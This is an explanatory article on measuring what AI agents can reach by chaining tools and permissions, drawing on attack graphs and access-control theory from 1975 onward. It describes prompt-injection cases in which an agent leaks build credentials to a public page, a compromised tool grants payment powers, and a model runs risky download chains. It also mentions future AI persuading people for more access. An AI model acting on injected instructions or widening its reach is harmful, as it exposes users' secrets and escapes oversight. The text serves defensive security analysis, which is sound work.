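# Measuring what an AI agent can reach: attack graphs applied to tools and permissions

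## Why single tools are the wrong unit to judge

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as functions for reading files or sending messages, and acting on the results. One way to judge how much harm an agent could do is to work out everything it could bring about by chaining its tools and permissions. The methods for this come from computer security, where an *attack graph* shows how single steps, many of them harmless on their own, combine into routes to an unwanted outcome. Researchers have drawn these graphs for computer networks since the late 1990s and for AI agents since about 2025.

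Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026), an essay from a company that sells security software, gives the example of an agent that helps a team with failed builds. A build is the automatic process that assembles and tests the team's software, and it fails when it stops with an error. The agent can read the build's log, which is private, and comment on the project's issue page, which is public. When a developer asks about a failed build, the agent reads the log, works out the cause and posts a summary.

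Then an outsider proposes a change to the code and hides a request in its description to put any keys from the log into the comment, as a debugging aid. The agent receives that description along with the developer's question, fetches the log, finds the credentials that the build system had printed there, and posts them on a public page. The four exposed secrets include a key to the company's cloud account and one to its payment service. Both functions did what their designers intended, the agent logged in with valid credentials, and a scan of the code finds no flaw. This is a demonstration, not an incident, and Snyk has a product to sell, but the code is short enough for anyone to check that neither function does anything wrong.

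The outsider uses *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that marking off untrusted text helps but is not a sufficient defence.

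This example also illustrates the remaining terms. A *tool* is a function the agent can call, and this agent has two. A *permission* is a right to perform an operation on a resource, held by the agent or by an identity it acts under. The permissions here are the right to read logs and the right to write comments. A *state* is a description of who holds which access and what has changed at a given moment. At the start, the secrets are only in the log. After one tool call, they are also in the text the model is working from, and after another, they are on the public page. A *step* is an allowed move from one state to the next.

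*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), a paper on limiting which tools an agent sees, has a compact notation for this. Every tool has a set R of things that must be in the state before the agent can use it, and a set E of things it adds. If the state at time t is s(t) and the agent calls tool a, then

s(t+1) = s(t) ∪ E(a).

Fetching a log requires a build number and gives the agent the log's text. Posting a public comment requires an issue number and some text. An agent with both tools can leak the log by posting the text it fetched, without any other mechanism.

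Designers choose how much a state records. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which tries to predict when an agent is about to break a rule, keeps only the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and how reversible its actions are. These have five, four and three levels respectively, which gives 60 states, few enough to list by hand. Such a state records that the agent has seen credentials, but not whose they were or where they went.

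The *reachable set* is all the states that any sequence of allowed steps can produce from a given starting point. For the build-log agent, it includes states in which a useful summary appears on the issue page and one in which the secrets appear there. The state with the exposed secrets became reachable when the team connected the second tool, whether or not anyone ever writes the hidden request. An *attack path* is one sequence of steps from the starting point to such a state, and in this case it is two calls long.

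Temporary states also count toward what agents can reach. In another of Snyk's examples, one agent grants a contractor access to a confidential report while a second agent checks for violations and revokes the grant. The report finishes downloading about a second before access is revoked, yet the final record looks correct.

### What a list of tool risks leaves out

The proposal is to assess a deployment by its reachable set instead of the familiar list of tools with a risk rating beside each. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* gives a low risk rating to tools that only read data, and a medium or high rating to tools that send, delete, share or pay. On that scale, the log reader is among the safest tools an agent could have. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed inventory format for agents, plots each agent by its autonomy and the tier of its riskiest tool, and finds seven of 13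 agents in the high-risk corner. An agent's highest tier stays the same when someone adds another tool of that tier or a lower one, even if the new tool completes a route. Both papers record more than these ratings (the inventory also covers data access and delegation between agents), but the ratings themselves describe one tool at a time.

A tool's low risk rating can also mislead because compromising the tool may give an attacker the agent's privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, including the power to approve payments. The guidance calls component-level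 analysis insufficient for agents and warns that they may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. It recommends a family of hazard-analysis methods from safety engineering and doesn't mention attack graphs, so it supports the case against judging tools singly better than it supports the use of attack graphs.

A leak doesn't require an attacker either. Snyk describes a user who asks for a report on the top five customers to be shared on Slack, a workplace chat service. A routing agent picks the public channel before any data has been retrieved. An analyst agent then queries the customer database, and a communications agent posts what it receives. Both agents are doing their jobs, but names, email addresses and account balances appear in a channel that outside partners can read.

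*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a study that ran automated tests on 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. Of the 365 vulnerabilities the study confirmed, 302 (83%) involved more than one tool. The share may well differ for other agents or testing methods, but this result suggests that reviewing tools one at a time does not catch most vulnerabilities.

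Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, studied 1,520 *skills*, add-on packages of instructions and scripts for coding agents, from a public registry called ClawHub. A scanner labelled each skill with any of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and the researchers defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. On their own, 651 skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills contained one.

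That number is too high, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound because their scanner errs on the side of flagging. A human reviewer, assisted by two language models, checked 200 of the flagged cases. Weighted to the whole registry, about 18% were real risks. Under one further assumption, that is about 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600. Checking skills one at a time could not find any of these pairs, because each skill passes on its own. The count also assumes that an agent can use all its installed skills in one session with no isolation between them, which is not true of every product. It leaves out combinations that need three or more skills.

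The problem grows as tools become easier to add. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect tools to models, a developer puts a service behind an MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol can call the server's tools. Several agents may share one server, and access can spread without anyone planning it. Pillar Security's *Insufficient Understanding of Agent Reachable Graph*, an entry in a security vendor's list of AI risks, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that could reach the personnel database through a shared MCP server that nobody had mapped. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* also places the risk in chains of actions, even when a company has introduced each component carefully. Invariant Labs, whose toxic flow analysis is one attempt to trace such chains, points out that a running agent may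 use any combination of its available tools.

### Permission, ability and propensity

Whether the build-log agent leaks its secrets depends on its permissions and on the model's capabilities and propensities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes these three factors. Permissions are the authorisations a system has to exercise its capabilities. Capabilities are the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources. Propensities are the behaviours it tends to display in real deployment.

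They also distinguish permissions from *affordances*, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. An agent might have a working connection to a social media site without permission to publish there, or the reverse. In reach analysis, a step is available only when the agent has both the permission and the affordance it requires.

In the build-log case, the permissions allow the leak. The agent's ability is hardly in doubt, since copying lines from a log into a comment takes little skill. Models would differ in propensity. Snyk's code uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model from 2025, and the agent followed the hidden instructions. A more cautious model might have summarised the error and ignored them. Swapping the model changes how likely the leak is, but not the permissions or the states they allow.

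Wang and colleagues installed risky pairs of skills and gave several models the same kind of request, to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the sequence in all 39 direct trials and issued the full chain in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused outright. The researchers then held the request fixed and varied only the skills. Compliance was highest, at 17 of 18 trials, with no skills installed. This result makes it harder to justify predicting behaviour from a list of skills. It also suggests that the host agent's built-in tools were already enough for the attempt, in which case a reach analysis that counted only the added skills would have missed that capability.

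*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that most evaluations of AI systems have measured ability, and that the measurement of propensities is less developed. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures propensity by giving a model simulated dangerous tools, so that the result reflects whether the model chooses to use them rather than whether it has the ability. Such results depend on the conditions of the test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that evaluations based on past data become outdated in open environments, where an agent may meet anyone, and that a deployer who is unsure of the conditions has to test capability instead.

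Reach analysis goes back one stage further, to permissions. These are practical to work with because they are written down in configuration files and access lists, and they do not depend on how the model happens to behave in a test. Stix and colleagues focus on permissions, affordances and deployment context because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level.

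A reachable set built from permissions alone overstates the danger because it treats steps that no present model could carry out the same as steps that any model could. It can also understate the danger if the written permissions differ from the real ones. Stix and colleagues think future systems may talk people into granting more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody has foreseen.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an earlier Apollo Research paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, presents a similar idea but starts from ability. It defines a system's *reachable capabilities* as what the system could do with its present affordances plus all those it could eventually make available to itself. Its example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could find a calculator if given a web browser. Finding the calculator takes some competence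 as well as a browser, so the definition combines ability with access, whereas the security methods start with access and address competence afterwards.

### Least privilege, one permission at a time

The standard advice on permissions is the principle of *least privilege*, which dates from 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact. The Australian Signals Directorate now gives the same advice for agents, and Dehghantanha reports a consensus in the research literature that least privilege is essential.

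Applying the principle of least privilege to the build-log agent's permissions one at a time removes neither of them, because the agent must read the log to explain a failure and must post to tell the team. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote of a *set* of privileges, so a reviewer who followed their wording closely would consider the two permissions together instead of working down a list.

Finer permissions do help. Snyk's essay discusses a Salesforce agent whose task was to summarise sales leads but which could search the whole customer database, and recommends giving it only the record it has to summarise. For the build-log agent, Snyk points to the missing check on what kind of data passes from the private log to the public comment. But nobody can know where to put that check until they see that the two permissions connect. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which the same essay recommends, is a rough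 way to spot such combinations. Under the rule, no agent should combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to change things outside itself. The build-log agent has all three, so it breaks the rule. But the rule doesn't trace a route, so an operator can't use it to decide which connection to cut.

### Parts from several fields

Little in the proposal is new. Access-control theorists already study what someone could eventually gain access to, network security researchers already use the graphs, and AI safety researchers already study what AI systems could do if they tried. The proposal's own contribution is to combine these into a measurement that developers would run alongside their other tests of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Wang and colleagues did something similar, but they measured a registry of add-ons, and they looked for forbidden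 combinations of capabilities without following data from step to step through a working deployment. It is unclear whether any developer has published a complete reach measurement as part of a frontier-model evaluation.

A complete account of what an agent can reach would be hard to produce, for a reason Saltzer and Schroeder had already identified. They posed the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara is allowed to change the rules on who has access, whether O'Hara is allowed to change the rules on who may change those rules, and so on.

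## Who can ever gain a right: access-control theory, 1976 to 1999

A year after Saltzer and Schroeder asked the question about O'Hara and file X, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) turned it into a mathematical problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* and proved that no general method can solve it. Parisel (2026) still cites their work in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* as background to limiting what AI agents can do.

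Their model centres on an *access matrix*, a table of who may do what at a given moment. It has a row for every *subject* (anything that acts, such as a running program) and a column for every *object* (anything a subject can act on, such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects get columns too, since one program can hold rights over another.

In one of their examples, two programs called Sam and Joe start with no rights at all. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, which makes Sam their owner, and then lets Joe execute the first and read the second. The matrix now looks like this:

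| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | none | none | own | own |
| **Joe** | none | none | execute | read |

The matrix is the state, and the steps are *commands*. A command checks for certain rights in certain cells and, if they are all there, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. The command Sam used to share Code, for instance, first checks that Sam owns Code. Commands have no loops or branches, so each one is easy to understand.

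The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting matrix, can put a particular right into a cell that did not have it. If so, the right can leak. The owner may want a leak, as when Sam shares Code, so Harrison and colleagues recommend first deleting from the matrix everyone the owner trusts not to pass the right on, then running the test. A right also counts as leaked if a command enters it and immediately deletes it, because a real program could copy the data in between. The contractor who finished downloading a report just before an agent revoked the access had such a short-lived right.

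### Why there is no general test

The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine.

Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's position on the tape and its internal state. Each move becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command also creates a new subject. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A method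 that always answered the safety question would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

This rules out a single procedure for all systems, but an analyst may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues say so, but later readers sometimes read the result too broadly. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners decide who gets access. For one well-known scheme of that type, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input size.

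Some restrictions make the question decidable, but they are often severe. One is to let each command perform only a single operation. Harrison and colleagues argued that the shortest route to a leak then has a limited length, so a computer can try every route up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that a proof about this case wrongly assumes that deletions never matter, and they supplied a corrected one. The single-operation restriction is severe because no command can both create a file and make someone its owner.

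Another option is to forbid creating new subjects and objects. The number of possible matrices is then finite, but the problem is still as hard as any that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and it probably takes exponential time. Real computers have limited room for new objects, so this result applies to them too.

A system can also forbid deletion. This makes it *monotonic*, meaning that an attacker never loses a privilege already gained. The notation in which each tool call only adds to an agent's state is also monotonic. According to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Harrison and Ruzzo found that safety in monotonic systems remains undecidable even if each command checks at most two rights, but becomes decidable if each checks only one.

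### Take and grant

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, so they studied one small, fixed set of rules, now known as the *take-grant model*. It replaces the matrix with a graph, in which an arrow from x to y is labelled with the rights that x has over y. If x has the *take* right over y, x can copy any right that y holds. If x has the *grant* right over y, x can give y any right that x holds. A subject can also create a new vertex, giving itself any rights over that vertex, and can give up rights it has.

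Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives an example in which vertex a starts with the grant right over vertex c, and c starts with the grant right over vertex b. At the start, a has no rights over b and cannot take anything from c.

1. a creates a new object d, with take and grant rights over it.
2. a grants c the grant right over d.
3. c uses that right to give d its own grant right over b.
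4. a takes the grant right over b from d.

Now a has a right over b. The original arrow only allowed a to give rights to c, but with c's help in the third step, a right moved from c to a. Bishop shows that this works for any two cooperating subjects joined by a take or grant arrow, whichever way it points.

That makes the safety test easy. In a graph with only subjects, x can get a right over y if a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects x to a subject that already has the right. Objects complicate the test because they cannot act. *Outline for January 12, 2007* (2007), a set of UC Davis lecture notes, gives the full theorem, which divides the graph into *islands*, or groups of subjects connected by take or grant arrows. Rights can also cross between islands over *bridges*, which are certain paths through objects. A computer can check this in *linear time*, meaning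 time proportional to the number of vertices and arrows, even though subjects may create as many new vertices as they like.

The test assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder also defines theft, in which nobody who held the right at the start grants it to anyone. These owners may still help in other ways, because Snyder notes that they could be duped into taking part. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a document is duped in much the same way, so full cooperation is a more plausible assumption for agents than for people.

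The build-log agent raises a different problem because nobody gains a right. The log's contents end up on a public page, but the outsider never gets permission to read the log, so an analysis that followed only the transfer of rights would miss the leak. Bishop and Snyder had added rules for this kind of information flow. Under their *pass* rule, a subject that can read z and write to x can move information from z to x, and the analyst records this by adding a dashed arrow to the graph. The rule applies to the build-log agent because the agent can read the log and write to the page.

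The take-grant model can be analysed quickly because it can express so few policies. In *Privilege Graph*, Dacier and Deswarte object that it cannot restrict what people grant, so it cannot express a policy such as "you may share this file but not that one". They consider the most promising compromise to be Ravi Sandhu's typed access matrix, which assigns a type to every subject and object. It can describe most practical policies and still allows a workable safety test in many cases. The difficulty of analysing a deployment therefore depends heavily on the kind of rules that govern it. A large deployment with simple rules may be easier to analyse than a small one in which agents can create new identities and change permissions under complicated conditions.

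### Turning one set of privileges into another

Dacier and Deswarte proposed the *privilege graph* in 1994 for systems in which people hand over many rights at once. Each node is a set of privileges. An edge from one node to another means that anyone who can acquire the first set can also acquire the second. Answering the safety question then means searching the graph for a path.

Their worked example has three users and two rules based on ordinary features of Unix. User a owns a start-up script that b runs, so a could alter the script and use it to read b's files. User b can edit a file in which c lists who may log in as c, so b could obtain c's rights to read and write. User a could therefore come to read a file that only c can read at the start, because there is a path from a's privileges to b's reading rights and from there to c's. However, a can never write to c's files, because the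 first link passes on only the right to read.

Neither feature is a flaw. The login list, a file named .rhosts, lets people share access without revealing a password. But if one user lists a colleague, and the colleague lists a third person, the third person can reach the first user's files without the first user's consent.

The method is efficient only if the privileges that people pass on are different from those the rules check. It also shows only whether a path exists, not how hard the path is to use. An analyst therefore has to count each password as either guessable or not, and will find almost any system unsafe if all of them count as guessable, or overlook weak passwords if none do. Dacier and Deswarte suggested giving each edge a weight for how hard it is to use.

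### Mean effort to failure

In *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*, Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1996) compare the attacker to someone in a maze of locked glass doors. The attacker can see into the next rooms but has no map, and the locks differ in quality. A good measure of security should rise as the routes to the target get longer, fall as more routes open, and depend mostly on the easiest route.

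Their measure is the average effort an attacker needs to reach the target. In Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, it has the name *mean effort to security failure*, or METF, by analogy with the mean time to failure of a machine. Each edge has a success rate λ, and the chance of succeeding before spending an amount of effort e is

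P(e) = 1 − exp(−λe).

The average effort for one step is therefore 1/λ, and on a single route the efforts add up. If several steps are open from state k, the average effort before one of them succeeds is E(k) = 1/Σλ(k,i), and the chance that the successful step leads to state i is λ(k,i) × E(k). The METF from state k is then

METF(k) = E(k) + Σ λ(k,i) × E(k) × METF(i),

where both sums run over the states one step away, and the METF at the target is zero.

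The result depends on how the attacker behaves. Under the *total memory* assumption, the attacker can return at any time to a step that was available earlier. Under the *memoryless* assumption, the attacker considers only the steps that the latest success opened.

Ortalo and colleagues tested the measure on a working Unix network with about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations. *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, a set of slides by two of the same researchers, Deswarte and Kaâniche, puts the number of machines at 300. For 13 months from June 1995, software scanned the shared file system daily for 13 common types of vulnerability, such as guessable passwords and start-up files that others could edit, and built 385 privilege graphs. The researchers asked how hard it would be for an ordinary user to gain the privileges of root, the account with full control, or of the administrators'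 group. They did not ask anyone to fix the problems they found, because they wanted to see whether the measures would respond sensibly to everyday changes. The journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo, 1999), reports nearly two years of monitoring.

The study compared both forms of mean effort to failure (METF) with the number of paths and the effort along the shortest path. A rise in METF suggests better security.

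| Event | Target | Change in number of paths | METF, memoryless | METF, total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 1995: one user gives nearly 600 others a means of attack | administrators' group | +3,445 | +108% | not computable |
| 18 October 1995: a user lets everyone edit a login list | root | +2 | −8% | −27% |
| The same event | administrators' group | +1 | +13% | −5% |
| 25 October 1995: a user's start-up files become open to attack by his group | root | +46 | +74% | not computable |
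| 21 March 1996: several direct attacks on root become possible, while some older routes close | root | 0 | −98% | −98% |

Counting paths is not enough, because in the March event the number of paths stayed the same while the effort needed to reach root fell almost to zero. At other times the number changed with little effect on the effort required, so an administrator who relied on the count would have faced many unimportant alarms. The shortest path changed too rarely, only three times in 13 months across both targets.

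The memoryless METF sometimes rose when security got worse. In August, more than 3,000 new but longer routes to the administrators' group appeared, and an attacker who never turns back was more likely to get stuck on one of them. The total-memory METF fell, as expected, each time a new weakness appeared and the researchers could calculate it.

None of this shows that METF predicts real attacks. Ortalo and colleagues placed each vulnerability on a four-level scale of difficulty, with success rates from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and call these values "rather arbitrary". Real attacks were too rare to compare against, so they judged the measures by whether the changes made sense. Deswarte and Kaâniche later wanted to study attackers through decoy computers, but did not expect even those to yield plausible attack rates. Ortalo and Deswarte also applied the approach beyond Unix file systems, to a medium-size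 bank agency, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization*.

The total-memory METF behaved best of the measures but also failed most often. To calculate it, the software has to follow every combination of privileges that an attacker might collect. In the 1996 paper, a privilege graph with only seven possible steps expands into dozens of states. On the real network, the calculation was possible only while there were relatively few paths. It failed for root after the event of 25 October, and for the administrators' group it had long gaps, with no value for any listed event from 30 January 1996 onwards. The measure was therefore missing after some of the largest increases in the number of paths. Phillips and Swiler independently developed a similar system, described in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. It calculates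 the shortest and nearly shortest paths, which takes much less computation than METF.

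## Attack graphs and the struggle to make them scale, 1998 to 2006

Phillips and Swiler, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, called their version an *attack graph* and credited the basic idea to a colleague, Fred Cohen. They wanted to improve on scanners, programs that check computers for known weaknesses. SATAN, a free scanner from 1995, goes through a checklist of services and settings on each machine, such as whether it shares files with any computer that requests them, and gives the administrator a list of things to fix. Phillips and Swiler objected that scanners do not check whether all the conditions for a complete attack hold, and do not connect weaknesses that do more harm together than apart. A list of an AI agent's tools with a risk rating for each has the same fault.

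Their system needs three inputs. *Attack templates* describe generic steps, the conditions each requires and the changes it makes. A *configuration file* describes the network, including its layout and the software and services on each machine. An *attacker profile* records what the attacker starts with, such as skills, hacking tools or physical access to a machine. A program matches the templates to the other two inputs and joins the matching steps into a graph. Each node is a stage of the attack and records which machines the attacker has reached, with what privileges, and what the attacker has changed so far. Each edge is one action by the attacker or by an unwitting helper.

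The attacker profile, which has no equivalent in Dacier and Deswarte's privilege graph, separates what a network permits from what a particular attacker can do, much as Stix and colleagues separate an AI system's permissions from its capabilities. An analyst can change the profile from a novice to a well-funded expert, leave the network as it is, and see which routes become available.

In one small example, the attacker wants an ordinary user's access to machine M. The attacker has a start-up disc and can physically reach machine B but not M. The program works backwards from the goal. Someone with accounts on both machines has set up M to accept logins from B without a password, so the attacker can use the disc to take control of B and then log in to M. The program also includes a branch in which the attacker starts M itself from the disc, but marks it as unreachable because it requires physical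 access to M. If someone later moved M to an unlocked room, that branch would become reachable.

Each edge has a weight, which can be the effort or time the step takes, or its probability of success. With effort as the weight, the easiest attack is the shortest path through the graph, and standard algorithms find it quickly. Probabilities multiply along a path instead of adding up, but their logarithms add up:

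−log(p₁ × p₂) = −log p₁ − log p₂.

The program can therefore use −log p as the length of each edge, so that the shortest path is the attack most likely to succeed. This works only if each step's chance of success does not depend on the other steps.

Phillips and Swiler expected the weights to be rough, because they would come from expert opinion, attack statistics and experiments. They therefore proposed finding every path within a chosen margin of the best one, using a method that other researchers had devised to compare biological sequences. An edge that lies on many of these paths is a good place for a defence. The administrator can add the defence to the configuration file and run the analysis again. Choosing the best set of defences for a given budget is much harder, and no known fast method can guarantee even a close approximation.

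At about the same time, security engineers were drawing *attack trees*, an idea that Bruce Schneier introduced to a wide audience in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the ways to achieve it branch out below. To steal a computer chained to a desk, a thief can cut the chain or open the lock, and can open the lock by picking it or getting the key. Some branches are alternatives, while others must all succeed together. An attack tree is easy to draw for one goal, but it does not by itself show which branches are possible on a particular network. Phillips and Swiler wanted software to work that out from data about the network, but they had not yet built a realistic graph from even 10 or 20 templates.

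### One node for every state

Sheyner, Haines and colleagues automated the process in 2002 with *model checking*, a technique for finding faults in circuits and communication protocols. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint the work in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, a report to the US Air Force. A model checker takes a description of a system and a property that should always hold, such as "the intruder never controls the database machine". If the property can fail, the checker produces a counterexample, which here is an attack. Ritchey and Ammann had already applied an ordinary model checker to networks, but it found only one attack at a time.

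Sheyner and colleagues modified a model checker to keep all the attacks. It finds every state the intruder can reach, discards those that can't lead to the goal, and keeps the steps between the rest. These form a *state graph*, in which each node describes the whole system. The researchers proved that the graph contains every attack the model allows and only states that are part of an attack.

In their test network, a firewall separates the internet from two machines, one of which runs the database. An alarm system watches traffic between the internet and both machines, but not traffic between the two. The intruder starts on the internet and can take four kinds of step. The graph shows that the intruder can reach the database undetected by taking over the other machine first. It also shows that if the defenders prevent this initial takeover, the intruder can still reach the database by another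 route, but will set off the alarm. Preventing any one of the other three kinds of step stops the intruder completely. For larger graphs, finding the smallest set of steps to prevent is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

The model of this small network has 91 yes-or-no facts, so in principle it could be in 2⁹¹ states, or more than 10²⁷. The intruder can reach only 101 of them, and the analysis took about five seconds. The researchers then added two machines, four kinds of attack, several flaws and a more flexible firewall. The model grew to 229 facts and 6,190 reachable states, and the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Building it took two hours, of which model checking took only five minutes. The rest was spent on the researchers' own procedure for generating the graph, which they were working to speed up, although faster code would not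 have reduced the number of states.

A system described by n yes-or-no facts has up to 2ⁿ states, so each new fact can double the total. Researchers call this *state explosion*. If an attacker can take over three machines independently, there are 2³ = 8 combinations of captured and uncaptured machines, and six possible orders for capturing all three. With 20 machines, there are 1,048,576 combinations. The state graph needs a node for each combination, even though every order of capture leads to the same final result.

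Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tested Sheyner's tool in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*. It took about 15 minutes to analyse a network of only 10 computers with five flaws each, and the resulting graph had 10 million edges. Removing paths that differ only in the order of independent steps would help, but the graph could still grow exponentially. Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, found that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines. According to MIT News, the first version of their own tool, NetSPA, became very slow beyond about 17. Ou and colleagues thought that a useful tool should handle between 1,000 and 10,000 machines.

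### Privileges that only accumulate

In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed avoiding the state explosion by assuming that attacks are monotonic, meaning that an attacker never loses privileges already gained. This is a reasonable approximation because breaking into a second computer does not usually require giving up the first.

With this assumption, the analysis can keep a single list of everything the attacker could obtain instead of tracking separate states. It repeatedly goes through all the possible steps, adding the results of every step whose conditions are already on the list, and stops when a full pass adds nothing. Since nothing leaves the list, each pass before the last must add at least one fact, so a system with 91 possible facts needs at most 92 passes. A state graph of the same system could have 2⁹¹ nodes. The order of the steps no longer matters, because taking one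 step never rules out another.

The running time is therefore *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Ammann and colleagues gave an upper limit proportional to |A|² × |E|, where |A| is the number of conditions that steps can require or produce and |E| is the number of possible steps. Ou, Boyer and McQueen pointed out that both numbers can grow with the square of the number of machines, N, because connections and attacks usually involve two machines. That makes the limit proportional to N⁶, so doubling the number of machines could multiply the work by 64. They considered this estimate very conservative but found no measurements on large networks to compare it with.

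This is consistent with Harrison and Ruzzo's finding that safety can be undecidable even in monotonic systems, because their systems can create new subjects without limit, so the list of facts may never stop growing. A network analysis starts from a fixed set of machines and accounts, which allows only a finite number of facts. An analyst who applies this method to AI agents must therefore also assume a fixed set of identities, which fails if agents can start other agents or open new accounts.

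### MulVAL's facts and rules

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) built a monotonic analysis from Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and if-then rules. The facts describe a particular network, for example that the web server runs a certain program or that the program has a certain flaw. Most come from scanners, firewall settings and a public database of flaws. Administrators add who the users are, where the important data is and who may use it.

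The rules describe how attacks work in general. One of them, in simplified form, is

reach(a, h₂) ← control(a, h₁) and connects(h₁, h₂).

Under one MulVAL rule, if attacker a controls machine h₁, and the network lets h₁ connect to h₂, then a can reach h₂. Under another, if an attacker can reach a program with a flaw that lets outsiders take it over, then the attacker can run code with that program's privileges. The notation for tool calls in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* has the same form, with the set R as the "if" and the set E as the "then". Researchers have since extended MulVAL to AI agents.

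MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The rules take up fewer than 400 lines in total. When somebody discovers a new flaw, the administrator usually only has to add a new fact, because the rules cover general methods of attack.

The main example has three machines. A web server is open to the internet, a file server stores files for the other machines, and a workstation holds a confidential project plan. The web server and the file server each have one flaw. MulVAL can derive the following chain:

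| | New fact | What it follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker can connect to the web server | The attacker is on the internet, and the outer firewall allows this connection |
| 2 | The attacker can run code on the web server | Fact 1 and the flaw in the web server |
| 3 | The attacker can connect to the file server | Fact 2, and the inner firewall lets the web server connect |
| 4 | The attacker controls the file server | Fact 3 and the flaw in the file server |
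| 5 | The attacker can change any file on the file server | Fact 4 |
| 6 | The attacker can change programs that the workstation uses | Fact 5, and the workstation loads these programs from the file server |
| 7 | The attacker controls the workstation | Fact 6, on the assumption that a user will eventually start one of the programs |
| 8 | The attacker can read and alter the project plan | Fact 7, and the plan is on the workstation |

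The attacker can take over the workstation without exploiting a flaw in it, because the administrators keep one shared copy of each program on the file server to avoid installing it on every machine. As with the build-log agent, an ordinary convenience completes the attacker's route.

MulVAL derives all these facts before it looks at the security policy, then compares what each person could access with what the policy allows and reports the differences. Even without a policy, it lists who can get access to what, which amounts to the reachable set expressed as privileges. In the example, the researchers suggest moving the web pages from the file server to the web server and blocking connections from the outer part of the network to the inner part. When they reran the analysis with these changes, the violations were gone.

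Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel also tried MulVAL on part of a working network with about 700 users. A scanner found four flaws on the workstations, and MulVAL showed that only one would have let an outsider in, while the other three required an account. Because the organisation trusted its account holders, the administrators could fix the one flaw and put off the other three repairs, which would have meant restarting machines that had been running for months. Delaying those repairs is safe only if everyone with an account can be trusted, and an agent that outsiders can steer through prompt injection could not be.

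MulVAL can also test a network against flaws nobody has found yet, by adding imaginary flaws to one or two programs at a time and checking whether the policy still holds. For a simulated network of 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, testing each program on its own took 12 seconds and testing every pair took 273 seconds. Without imaginary flaws, MulVAL needed 3.85 seconds for 1,000 simulated machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000, so doubling the network roughly quadrupled the time.

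### From a list of facts to a graph

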